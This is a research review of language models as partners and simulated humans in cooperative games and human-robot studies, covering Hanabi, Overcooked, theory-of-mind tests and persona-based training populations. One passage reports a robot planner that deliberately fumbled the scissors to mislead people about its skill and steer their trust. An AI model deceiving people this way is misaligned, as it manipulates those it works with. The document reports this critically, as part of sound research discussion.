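Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They take turns to play a card, discard one or give one of a limited number of hints, and try to build five coloured sequences in order. A perfect score is 25, and the game ends after three wrong plays. A good hint depends on what the other player already knows and how they will interpret it. Trained agents scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3, GPT-4o 8.3, GPT-3.5 1.3 and Mixtral 8x7B 0.3.

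Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games partly to reasoning about beliefs. In Overcooked, a player can see everything and mostly needs to pick the next useful job, while in Hanabi each move requires some thought about what the partner believes. Their tests suggest that careless mistakes matter more. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo used one step to interpret its partner's actions and another to check its chosen move for fatal errors. Removing the first step lowered its score from 13.3 to 10.3. Removing the second as well lowered it to 4.3, a drop twice as large, and the team lost all its lives in every game.

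The language model had one advantage over the trained agents, which was that its score dropped less with unfamiliar partners. A Hanabi agent trained by self-play fell from 23.7 points with its copy to 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar agents. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.7 with its copy, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. It seems to rely less on private conventions, which is useful in a training partner. But language models may share habits with others in their family. In a stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four models from different families never coordinated without messages, while models from the same family cooperated 52 per cent of the time.

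### What newer models change

Newer models play Hanabi much better. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five copies. The best, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10.

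Scores depended heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a simple prompt, but only 6 in an earlier benchmark. When Ramesh and colleagues added strategy advice and a list of what each hidden card could be, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about 4. When the models instead had to track the cards in their own notes, as people do in their heads, o3 lost about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. A prompt that works well for one simulated player may therefore be a poor choice after an upgrade to another model.

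These models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. *DuoCook* (2026), a visual benchmark inspired by Overcooked, tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.3, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. However, the same model controls both cooks, so the benchmark tests how well it divides the work between them, not how well it plays with an unfamiliar partner.

Another benchmark, *EnactToM* (2026), suggests that understanding a partner and acting on that understanding are separate skills. In its hard cooperative tasks, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions about what others believed, but completed only 3 per cent of the tasks that depended on those beliefs. The figures for a Gemini Pro model were 61 and 8 per cent. In the standard tasks this gap disappeared, and the Gemini model did better at the tasks than at the questions.

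Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, found a similar gap in Overcooked. A language model would correctly recognise that its partner had switched jobs, but carry on with a plan that no longer made sense. Their remedy is a small program that tracks the partner's likely job ψ and updates its belief b after each batch of observed actions:

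new b(ψ) ∝ old b(ψ) × probability of the observed actions if the partner is doing ψ

Before each update, the program checks how likely the latest actions were under its current best guess. If they were very unlikely and the guess had been stable and confident, the program interrupts the model's current task and requests a new plan. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards but needed more than 100 new plans per game, roughly a hundred times as many.

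This kind of stubbornness may come from the translation program more than from the model. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), players submit numbers that have to add up to a target, and language models changed their choices more than people did. The model makes a new choice every round in that game, while in Overcooked it commits to a job that takes many steps. A designer who wants a simulated cook to switch jobs as often as a person does therefore has to adjust how often the program queries the model, and would need recordings of people to know what rate to aim for.

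### Delay and faster policies

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes synchronous environments, which pause while the model reasons, from real-time environments, which keep changing. Training with a simulated human can be synchronous, so a slow model makes training take longer but does not affect play. A game with a real person cannot pause for each reply, so delay is a bigger problem when the language model is the collaborator.

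Liu and colleagues measured its effect in a version of Overcooked where players make about three moves a second and can talk to each other. In their agent, GPT-3.5 interprets the human's messages and replies to them. Llama 2 13B, a smaller and faster model, picks the next task from 21 options, and a script carries it out. Sixty people, 15 on each of four maps, played with this agent and with two simpler ones. The scores below are from the fastest map.

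| Agent | Seconds to choose a task after a command | Seconds per move | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and script | 4.16 | 0.61 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2 13B and script | 2.30 | 0.28 | 71.2 |
| All three parts | 1.07 | 0.08 | 117.2 |

GPT-3.5 took 4.16 seconds to choose a task, enough time for the human to make about 12 moves. When the agent relied on GPT-3.5 alone, only 27 per cent of its attempts to serve a dish achieved anything, compared with all of the full agent's attempts. Speed explains only part of this gap. When Llama chose a task, the program added a hand-written estimate of each task's value to the model's preference, and the agent that used only GPT-3.5 did not have this help.

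Other real-time tests found the same trade-off. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), fast models were not good enough at Overcooked and good ones were too slow. Some scored below zero because of penalties for missed orders, and a simple scripted agent beat them all. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) reports that combining a quick process with a slower planning process worked better than either alone, particularly under time pressure. When *ROAR* (2026) imposed real-time limits on models in a multiplayer shooting game, performance dropped most in the cooperative level, which suggests that cooperation may be especially vulnerable to delay.

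A more thorough solution is to do all the reasoning before the game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had GPT-4o write a policy as ordinary code. One set of if-then rules predicts what the partner is doing, and another chooses the agent's next task based on that prediction. The program plays test games with a simulated partner, and GPT-4o reads the log, identifies a rule that caused trouble and proposes a change. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. After ten rounds of this process, the code plays without the language model.

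In one kitchen, the first version of the code fetched a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. Correcting this and other rules for handling dishes raised the average score from 160 to 187. Across the five standard kitchens, the finished code took 97 per cent less time per decision than two agents that query a language model as they play. Twenty people also played with it, and it had the highest average score in every kitchen, ahead of versions that used predictions about the partner less or not at all. Zhang and colleagues left one of the slower language-model agents out of this study because its delays made play impractical.

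They used the code as the collaborator, but the same method could produce a simulated human. Code like this would be fast enough for reinforcement learning, and a designer could read the rules to check which assumptions about people are built into them. But GPT-4o would have to revise the rules to match recordings of human play, because revising them for a higher score would produce a simulated human who cooks better than most people.

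A simulated human that acts faster than a real one also has to be slowed down. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a version of Overcooked that runs at ten steps a second. Agents can act at every step, but people take only three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed their agents to match. Without a similar limit on the simulated human, a collaborator would train with a partner about three times as fast as a real one, and could learn to expect onions and dishes much sooner than a person would deliver them.

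## Language models as stand-ins for what a human partner expects and prefers

A human partner may have preferences that a game's score doesn't capture, such as which soup to make. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem in a game kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster. When Yu and colleagues trained a Fictitious Co-Play population there, every member settled on onion soup, and the collaborator trained with them learned to make only that. If a human partner started a tomato soup, the collaborator added onions to the pot, and the mixed soup earned no points.

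Their remedy gives each simulated partner a hidden reward, which the collaborator cannot see:

hidden reward = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_m n_m

Each n counts how often an event happens, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w sets how much that event counts towards the partner's reward. The program draws the weights at random and trains a partner to maximise the total, alongside an agent that plays for the ordinary score. It then discards partners whose event counts are too similar, adds an equal number of partners that play for the ordinary score, and trains the collaborator with the mixture. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. But that reward may not be a weighted sum of the events the designer listed, and the proof does not cover people who adapt to their partner.

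With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new collaborator scored 278 points, while three collaborators from ordinary population training scored between 16 and 23. The difference was smaller with 60 volunteers split across five kitchens, partly because people who want a high score can give up on tomatoes. Even so, in the Distant Tomato kitchen, the new collaborator correctly added a tomato to a half-filled pot an average of 1.4 times per game, while the others never did. It lost almost nothing with people who preferred onions.

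The method depends on a designer who knows which events people might care about. This is manageable in a soup kitchen but hard in a hospital or a home, where a language model might be able to list those events.

### Asking a language model what people expect

*Preference Proxies* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether a language model could answer questions about preferences in a person's place. The study gave the same prompts to eight GPT models, from the small text-ada-001 to GPT-4. Three of the prompts concerned explicability, how well a robot's behaviour matches what an observer expects, so even a sensible action can be inexplicable to an observer who does not know the reason for it.

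| Situation | What the person does not know | Expected answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rover drives to a neighbouring square and straight back | It went there to look around | The detour makes no sense | The same, for the right reason |
| A robot tucks in its arms before it moves | It could topple over otherwise | The tuck makes no sense | The same, for the right reason |
| A rescue commander chooses between two medical kits on a map | Which kit is heavier | The nearer kit | The lighter kit |

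The expected answers came from earlier research on robot planning. The tests are rather weak. The second prompt describes the need to tuck as "not obvious" to the human, which reveals most of the answer. The third is about what the person would do, not whether a robot's action makes sense. With one question per situation, luck also affects the results. Only text-curie-001 chose the expected medical kit for the right reason, and it failed the other two tests.

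The other prompts described Overcooked and asked for seven sub-tasks that a human player would consider reasonable. Verma and colleagues counted how many of the sub-tasks matched Yu and colleagues' list of seven events, such as putting an onion in a pot or taking a dish from the dispenser.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game in general | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4 | 3 | 3 |
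| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 5 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-4 did no better than older models in the specific kitchens. This may be weak evidence of how well it understands people, since Yu and colleagues used such events to build random rewards and did not ask players what they expected. GPT-4 also tended to combine several actions by both players into one item, so the count depended on how the researchers judged a match.

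Verma and colleagues also had seventeen participants watch one-minute videos of the game, write their own lists, and compare them with GPT-4's. On average, they rated the agreement at 3.8 out of 5. When asked whether a person had written GPT-4's list, they gave an average of 3.5, though their answers varied widely. The agreement rating is encouraging, but there is only one way to make onion soup in the game, so any two sensible lists will look alike.

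A second comparison counted how many of a model's items appeared on at least one participant's list. GPT-4 scored seven out of seven. This is a lenient test, because an item passes even if 16 of the 17 participants would never have thought of it. If a fraction q of people would list an item, the chance that at least one of 17 does so is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁷

This figure is 83 per cent for an item that only one person in ten would list. The test also does not penalise leaving out something that nearly everyone listed. The much older text-davinci-001 also scored seven out of seven, although it had matched only one of the seven expected events in Asymmetric Advantages.

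### Chopped onions and the lighter kit

One of GPT-4's seven sub-tasks was to chop the onions on a board, which players do in the commercial game but can't do in Overcooked-AI. At least one participant probably listed chopping too, since all seven of GPT-4's items passed the comparison with participants. Nearly half of the participants included at least one step that Overcooked-AI does not allow.

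The effect on a trained agent depends on how the designer uses the list. If the designer rewards the events on it, chopping has no effect because it never happens. But if a simulated cook refuses to put unchopped onions in the pot, the collaborator learns to fill every pot by itself and may get in the way of a real person who is bringing onions. Real people might make the same mistake at first, but they would look for a chopping board, fail to find one and carry on. A simulated human needs some way to learn from the game that it can't chop onions. Offering it only legal moves, as the Overcooked programs in the previous section do, also avoids the problem.

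GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Forced Coordination when it planned for the AI player to fetch the onions, which only the human could reach. A simulated human following that plan would wait for onions that cannot arrive, and the pair would receive no reward for the collaborator to learn from.

The medical kit is a more troubling case because choosing the lighter one is a legal move, so no program would reject it. GPT-4 said it chose that kit because it was closer to the treatment area and lighter. The commander can see the distances on the map, so a real person might choose the same kit. But GPT-4 had the weights in its prompt and was then asked to imagine someone who did not know them.

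Suppose a robot trains with a simulated commander who always avoids the heavy kit. Telling the commander which kit is heavy never changes the outcome, so if speaking takes time, the robot learns to say nothing. A real commander then walks to the heavy kit because it is nearer, and finds out too late that it is hard to carry. Training would not reveal this problem, because the simulated commander never needed the warning.

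### Separating what the person knows from what the model knows

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) followed up with *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, for which they wrote 20 situations and put them to 100 people and to GPT-4. They asked, for example, whether an observer would find a robot's behaviour explicable or predictable, or could tell its goal. GPT-4's answers were close to people's. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as an answer, GPT-4 was right in only one of the 20 situations. When 20 people watched a video in which the robot was blurred beyond recognition, 15 chose "Can't say" and the other five chose "No", which is also defensible.

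*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to locate the failure more precisely. In one, a tin of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5 per cent of the questions about what the character knew, 64.4 per cent of those about what they would do, and 40 per cent of those about whether their action was reasonable, where guessing would give 50. It nearly always recognised what the character did not know, but often predicted and judged their actions as if they did know. *EnactToM*, the benchmark of cooperative tasks in the previous section, found a similar gap.

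Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67 to 97 per cent when the prompt included a reminder of the model's own answer to the first question, but only to 77 per cent when the model was told to think step by step. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), the same kind of reminder raised the score of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 29 to 63 per cent. The same model did worse on a benchmark of beliefs that change during a story, where the best method raised its accuracy from 20 to only 33 per cent. That is a concern for training, since a partner's beliefs change throughout a shared task.

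*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing for the medical kit error. A model plays a character in a scene, and its prompt includes speech that the character cannot hear or understand. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs, such as where someone put a mirror. If the character names the right place in both scenes, the model is using the hidden fact. Zhang subtracts mentions of the twin's fact to correct for lucky guesses.

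When eleven open-weight models simulated a character, they used information from speech in a language the character did not know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech out of earshot 72 points more often. Most of these models could correctly identify what the character had heard. Facts hidden from the character also affected its actions. In four models, changing the hidden object's location in the prompt shifted where the character chose to search by 49 to 63 points.

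Current proprietary models do much better. GPT-6 Sol stayed within 1 point of the guessing baseline and Claude Opus 5.5 within about 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but more reasoning cut this to 3. The gap between open and proprietary models matters because researchers who run a simulated human on their own hardware need an open-weight model. Good behaviour can also depend on formatting. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt laid out the scene data.

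The most reliable fix was to remove from the prompt whatever the character could not perceive. Across the open-weight models, this reduced the use of hidden facts from 61 points to zero, with no loss in the use of permitted ones. For the rescue commander, it would mean deleting the weights. A game simulator can remove hidden facts automatically if it records what each player can see. This is harder with a description of a real situation, because someone has to decide what the person knows.

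### Planning with a predicted person

Zhang and Soh, whose work on predicting trust was introduced in the first section, also used a language model to decide what a robot should do. They write the human model as p(z | x), where x is the text description in the prompt and z is whatever the robot needs to know about the person, such as their trust or their next action.

The study also tested the language models on two datasets besides the trust ratings. SocialIQA has 1,954 test questions about everyday social situations, each with three possible answers. GPT-3.5 got 72 per cent right and the smaller Flan-T5 82 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for an older model trained on the task. MANNERS-DB has 800 test cases in which a robot does something in a home, such as vacuuming near a group of people. Fifteen people rated each action from very inappropriate to very appropriate, and both language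 models predicted the average rating slightly better than a model built for the purpose.

If z is the person's next action b, a planner can use p(z | x) as the human's policy. For each action a that the robot could take, it averages over the person's likely responses:

V(s) = max over a of Σ_b p(b | s, a) · [r(s, a, b) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The situation includes the history because trust depends on the robot's past actions. The planner repeats this calculation until the values settle, then picks the best action in each situation. The resulting plan is a best response to the predicted person, found without trial and error.

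Zhang and Soh first tested a language model's predictions of human behaviour on a table-clearing task in which both the robot and the person were simulated. For each object, the person can let the robot take it or step in and take it themselves. A wine glass earns 3 points if the robot succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, and stepping in earns nothing. A person trying to maximise points should let the robot try the glass only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. With GPT-3.5 predicting the person's choices, the planner earned 6.17 points on average, the same as a planner with a trust model built for this task.

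They then ran a study with 65 people, who watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty utensils and chose at each turn whether to let it continue. A good handover earned 1 point, a bad one lost 1, and stepping in earned nothing. The robot could pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors reliably, but it always dropped the knife, which lost 10 points. The participants did not know this. Under a basic plan, the robot passed all four objects in order. Under the plan based on GPT-3.5, it passed the spatula and the whisk. If the person had trusted it up to that point, it then deliberately fumbled the scissors so that the person would pick up the knife themselves.

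The fumble lowers the score by 2 points, because the robot loses 1 instead of earning 1. It is worthwhile if it makes people at least 20 percentage points less likely to let the robot handle the knife. Of the 20 people who saw the fumble, 2 let the robot pass the knife, compared with 14 of 15 who had trusted the basic robot throughout and seen it pass the scissors properly. Overall, 28 per cent of people with the GPT-3.5 plan let the robot pass the knife, compared with 64 per cent with the basic plan. The average score was −1.88 with the GPT-3.5 plan and −4.24 with the basic plan.

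This result supports planning for people's trust, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was especially good at predicting it. The basic plan ignored trust, and a rule to always fumble the scissors might have worked just as well. The robot also misled people about its skill with scissors, when a spoken warning about the knife might have been enough. Zhang and Soh suggest verbal communication as an alternative to explore in future work.

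The model's main error was to predict that people who did not trust the robot with the whisk would not trust it with the knife either. Five people stepped in to take the whisk, so the planner offered the knife next, and all five let the robot pass it. They explained that the knife had a handle like that of the spatula, which the robot had already managed, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to grip. These five people account for more than half of the nine knife drops under the GPT-3.5 plan. The prompt did not describe the handles, so the language model could not take them into account.

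### Typical answers and individual preferences

In *Preference Proxies*, Verma and colleagues conclude that a language model is a reasonable proxy for human preferences but not a substitute for people. Preferences differ between people, change over time and are sometimes unknown even to the person who has them. A general model can at best supply common preferences, but this would still reduce how often an agent has to ask its human partner.

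The proxy also falls short on variety. As the first section mentioned, GPT-3.5's answers about whether a robot's behaviour was appropriate, which came from MANNERS-DB, varied less than people's. Zhang and Soh measured this with entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally common. The entropy of the model's answers divided by the entropy of people's answers is 1 if both sets vary equally. For GPT-3.5 the ratio was 0.645. If people split evenly between two answers, a model with that ratio would give one of them about 84 per cent of the time.

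Flan-T5 had the opposite problem, with a ratio of 1.28, yet its distribution of answers was closer to people's overall. Entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, so a model can match people's spread while favoring different answers. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature would therefore increase its ratio without necessarily making its answers more like people's.

Newer models' answers still vary too little. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSocialBench*, asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 household situations, such as when its owner is upset but busy working. They asked seven recent models the same questions, giving each model 16 personas. When equal numbers of answers were compared, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, while the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46. The average entropy of the models' answers was between 36 and 77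 per cent of people's.

Some of the human variation may not reflect stable preferences. Xu and colleagues showed each participant one situation twice, and 56 of 99 people changed their first choice. A simulated human may need to reproduce this inconsistency, which a persona with a fixed preference would not do.

A language model can also rank options much as people do but misjudge how much people like them. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeated three studies of people's opinions about robots, with language models as the participants. GPT-4's ratings of what a robot should say or do after events such as a mistake had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's, and its ratings of how desirable, intentional or surprising a behaviour was had a correlation of 0.83. But the models often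 gave higher ratings than people did, particularly to a robot announcing what it was about to do. An agent trained on these ratings would probably announce its actions more than people want. No model came close to people's answers in the third study, on whether people judge the same behaviour differently in a robot and in a human.

For a robot with no information about its owner, a typical answer may still be useful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the action that GPT-5.6 Sol chose most often across its personas was a participant's first choice 41 per cent of the time. Because participants disagreed with each other, choosing one action per situation could have matched at most 49 per cent of first choices. Participants marked the model's choice as inappropriate only 12 per cent of the time. A robot that followed the model's choices would seldom do something its owner objected to, but its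 owner would have preferred a different action more than half the time.

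## Using language models to create many different partners

A collaborator trained with one simulated human learns to work with that one, however realistic it is. If the simulated cook always fetches the onions, the collaborator never has to, so the pot stays empty when a real person picks up a dish instead. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested how many partners it takes to avoid this. They trained collaborators in an open Overcooked kitchen with one to eight different partners written by a language model, kept the total amount of training the same, and tested them with four unfamiliar partners. Every collaborator trained with only one or two partners scored about zero with at least one of the four. With three or more training partners, the average score with the least compatible test partner rose to as much as 39 points.

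A language model can create different partners in two ways. It can play the partner live, with a different persona in its prompt from game to game, or it can write a set of partner policies as code before training starts. A live model can talk and respond to situations nobody planned for, but code is much faster. Teiletche and colleagues found that an episode took 110 seconds with a language model choosing every action and 10 seconds with code.

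### Writing the partners as code

Their method, PopGen, first gives Gemini 3 Flash an explanation of the game and has it generate descriptions of ways to play, such as an "onion-to-pot master" in Overcooked. The model must generate twice as many descriptions as the designer needs and give a probability for each, which encourages some less obvious ones. In a second request, it merges overlapping descriptions and keeps the best.

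To measure variety, the researchers convert each description into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1, and average the distance between pairs:

D = average over all pairs of √(2(1 − eₖ · eₗ))

D is zero if all the descriptions mean the same thing. Nonsense can easily score a high D, so a judge model also rates each description's realism, relevance and specificity, for a total of up to 15. When the generating model wrote each description without seeing the others, quality was 14.45 and D was 0.446. PopGen raised D to 0.728, while quality fell to 12.74.

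Next, the model turns each description into a Python function that takes the state of the game and returns an action. The function plays several games with a fixed scripted partner, and a model that can read images decides whether each game fits the description. The share of games that fit is the policy's adherence. If adherence is too low, Gemini 3 Pro diagnoses the problem and Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the code, for up to five attempts. In a food-gathering game, for example, one partner's first version swapped north and south, and the diagnosis led to a correct version. Across four games, these revisions raised adherence from 57 to 80 per cent in the starting positions used for the revisions, but only to 66 per cent in new ones.

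Finally, the collaborator trains using PPO with four of these partners, whose code stays fixed. PopGen ranks the partners by how well the collaborator scores with them, from 1 for the best score to 4 for the worst, and picks each in proportion to its rank, so the hardest partner appears in 40 per cent of games and the easiest in 10 per cent.

An earlier method, SemDiv, instead has the language model write a reward function for each description, then trains a partner to maximise it. Teiletche and colleagues compared all three ways of turning a description into a partner.

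| How the partner works | Seconds to create | Seconds per episode | Adherence in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses every action | None | 110.1 | 49% |
| Training with a language-model-written reward | 2,879 | 11.7 | 43% |
| Language-model-written code | 8.1 | 9.8 | 66% |

Reward functions did worst in the food-gathering game, where their adherence was only 13 per cent. A partner can often collect a reward without playing as intended, whereas code specifies the actions directly. Collaborators trained with code partners also outscored those trained with reward-function partners in all four games, although both sets of partners came from the same descriptions. In a hunting game, however, the live model was more faithful than code, with adherence of 93 per cent compared with 74 per cent.

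Even with code, about a third of the games do not fit the description. The diversity score measures the descriptions, so it can overstate how differently the partners play.

### Scores with scripted partners

PopGen's collaborator had the highest average score in all four games. In Overcooked it averaged 121 points, compared with 86 for CoMeDi, a population method that trains each new partner to play well with itself but badly with the existing ones. These scores include points for stages of cooking as well as for delivered soups.

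| What the test partner does | PopGen | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions only | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

PopGen's lead comes almost entirely from the second partner. With the other three, CoMeDi averaged 88 points and PopGen 47. PopGen's results also varied a lot across its five training runs. Its average score with the worst partner in each run was 31, with a standard deviation of 45, so some runs must have failed almost completely with one partner. PopGen's lead was clearer in the food-gathering and hunting games.

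The older methods probably had too little training to compete. The researchers examined 20 of the self-play agents used as partners for these methods, and serving soup made up about 0 per cent of each agent's cooking steps. The Fictitious Co-Play population had 12 members, compared with 96 in the original study, and the collaborators trained in Overcooked for 4 million steps instead of a billion. The comparison therefore does not show that PopGen would beat a full-size version of Fictitious Co-Play.

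No real people took part, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a human study is still necessary. They wrote the test partners without a language model and kept them hidden from PopGen, which makes the test fairer. But each test partner sticks to a single job, much like the characters PopGen generates. A partner who switches jobs, such as by loading onions for a minute and then leaving to find a dish, would be a harder test.

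### Personas that play live

*CollabBench* (2026) uses a language model to play each partner during training. It adds personas to two games. One is Overcooked with an extra action for sending messages. In the other, two players search a home for objects and bring them to the right place, and each sees only part of the home.

The researchers based the personas on the Big Five, a standard theory that describes personality by five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They set each trait to low, medium or high and had several language models play the games in character. They then cut the games into short segments and grouped similar ones, and a language model summarised each group as a profile linking a personality to a way of playing. One profile describes an anxious player who keeps asking for confirmation and picks things up only to drop them again. A judge model deducted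 points from profiles whenever the player's reasoning did not fit the personality or the actions did not fit the reasoning, and experts checked the highest-scoring profiles.

In training, DeepSeek-V3.1 plays these profiles and the collaborator is Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. At each turn it writes its reasoning, a message and an action. The learning algorithm is a variant of GRPO that compares individual turns as well as whole games. In the household game, the efficiency reward is

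exp(−0.025 × max(0, steps − 40))

A pair that finishes within 40 steps earns a reward of 1, and a pair that takes 80 steps earns 0.37. In the cooking game, the reward is instead the score divided by 100. At each turn, the collaborator also earns an affective reward meant to make it pleasant to work with. A judge model that knows the partner's profile gives up to 0.25 for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. Sending a message adds another 0.01, and an invalid action subtracts 0.1.

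The table gives results with the simulated partners, averaged over the two player positions.

| Collaborator | Household game, steps to finish | Cooking game, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 67.6 | 100.8 |
| GPT-5.2 without this training | 65.2 | 136.2 |
| Planning program with no language model | 67.0 | – |
| Fictitious Co-Play | – | 108.7 |

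Training clearly helped the small model, but it only caught up with the planning program in one game and stayed behind Fictitious Co-Play in the other. Neither the planning program nor Fictitious Co-Play can send messages, which matters if the goal is a partner that is pleasant as well as fast. In the household game, the trained model's empathy score rose from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, but its helpfulness score reached only 1.4. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and gave these scores, so they may partly reflect that one model's biases.

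The cooking result is also little evidence of how well the collaborator would do in new kitchens, because all five cooking scenarios were used for both training and testing. In the household game, the researchers trained the collaborator in 40 scenarios and tested it in 10 others. They made the training profiles by slightly altering test-scenario profiles that they had left out of the evaluation, so the personalities in training and testing came from the same source even though the test tasks were new.

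Fifteen people then played the household game with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained for efficiency alone, and one trained with both rewards. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. Participants rated the version trained with both rewards higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the version trained for efficiency alone as efficient but cold. This is good evidence that people notice the effect of the affective reward.

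The results with human players don't show that the personas helped, because everyone played with models trained on the personas or with the untrained original. The researchers also trained a version without personas, but tested it only in simulation. It too became much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and its affective scores dropped sharply. The personas may therefore matter more for conversation than for completing the task, though a test with people would have to confirm this.

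### Human variety and imagined variety

*CollabBench*'s pipeline uses no recordings of human play. Language models acted out the personalities, summarised the results and judged which profiles were convincing. To support the profiles' realism, the paper reports that they produce different and plausible scores, with organised players doing well and hesitant ones badly. The profiles' scores were also similar whether DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen2.5-72B played them, with a correlation of 0.82 in the household game. But two models trained on much the same text could produce similar scores without simulating people accurately.

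The filter may even remove some human variety. *CollabBench* gives a player with low openness who often sends messages as an example of an inconsistency to remove. In the Big Five, openness covers curiosity and imagination, while talkativeness belongs to extraversion, so a real person could easily combine the two. People are also less consistent than the filter requires. In the household survey in the previous section, more than half of the participants changed their first choice when they saw the same situation again.

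Imagined variety can still be useful because, as the second section explained, a population needs only one member who acts enough like the person. The others can be unrealistic as long as the collaborator learns to work well with that one. A designer could check for such a member by using recordings of many people to find the persona that best predicts each person's actions. If no persona predicted someone well, the population would be missing that kind of partner, such as the participants in the 2019 Overcooked study who stood in the agent's way to see what it would do. Neither PopGen nor *CollabBench* includes this check.

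Unrealistic partners also waste training time, especially if the collaborator meets them often. If one of PopGen's four partners plays in a way that no person would, and no collaborator can score well with it, it will always rank as the most difficult and take up 40 per cent of training. PopGen's quality score is meant to remove such partners at the start, but it relies on another language model to judge realism.

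### Testing with simulated personalities

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, used personas to test collaborators, not to train them, and ran a study with people. Their training method, influence-based team steering, uses no language models. It first trains five teams, giving extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful in the next few steps, and then trains a collaborator with members of these teams. A second network identifies which team the current game most resembles, and the collaborator gets extra reward for moving the game towards the style of a higher-scoring team.

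In the simulated test, GPT-5-mini played each partner with one of three personalities. The agreeable partner gives way and hands things over, the extraverted one commits early and takes the lead, and the neurotic one hesitates and avoids risky handovers. The test used three Overcooked kitchens and teams of two and three. The steering method averaged 186.9 points, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, 133.7 for maximum-entropy population training (which rewards partners for acting differently from each other), and 110.6 for Fictitious Co-Play.

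Thirty people then played in the same kitchens with collaborators from the best three methods, ten alone with the collaborator and twenty in pairs. The steering method was significantly better in 4 of its 12 comparisons with the other two. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed real differences in the other eight comparisons.

The simulated test with GPT-5-mini as the partner gave the right ranking but a lead that was far too large. In Pipeline, a kitchen where players pass onions along a chain, the two-player steering agent scored 107 per cent more than the agent from maximum-entropy training when each played with GPT-5-mini. With people, it scored 16 per cent more (251 points to 217). An ordinary simulated test with trained agents as partners had given a lead of 16.5 per cent, much closer to the result with people, though a match in one kitchen could be a coincidence.

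The other two methods also changed order. GAMMA beat maximum-entropy training on average with the GPT-5-mini partners, but with people it scored lower in both settings where the steering method had a significant lead (174 to 217 in two-player Pipeline and 423 to 435 in three-player Forced Coordination). Sheng and Paleja did not test whether these differences between GAMMA and maximum-entropy training were significant.

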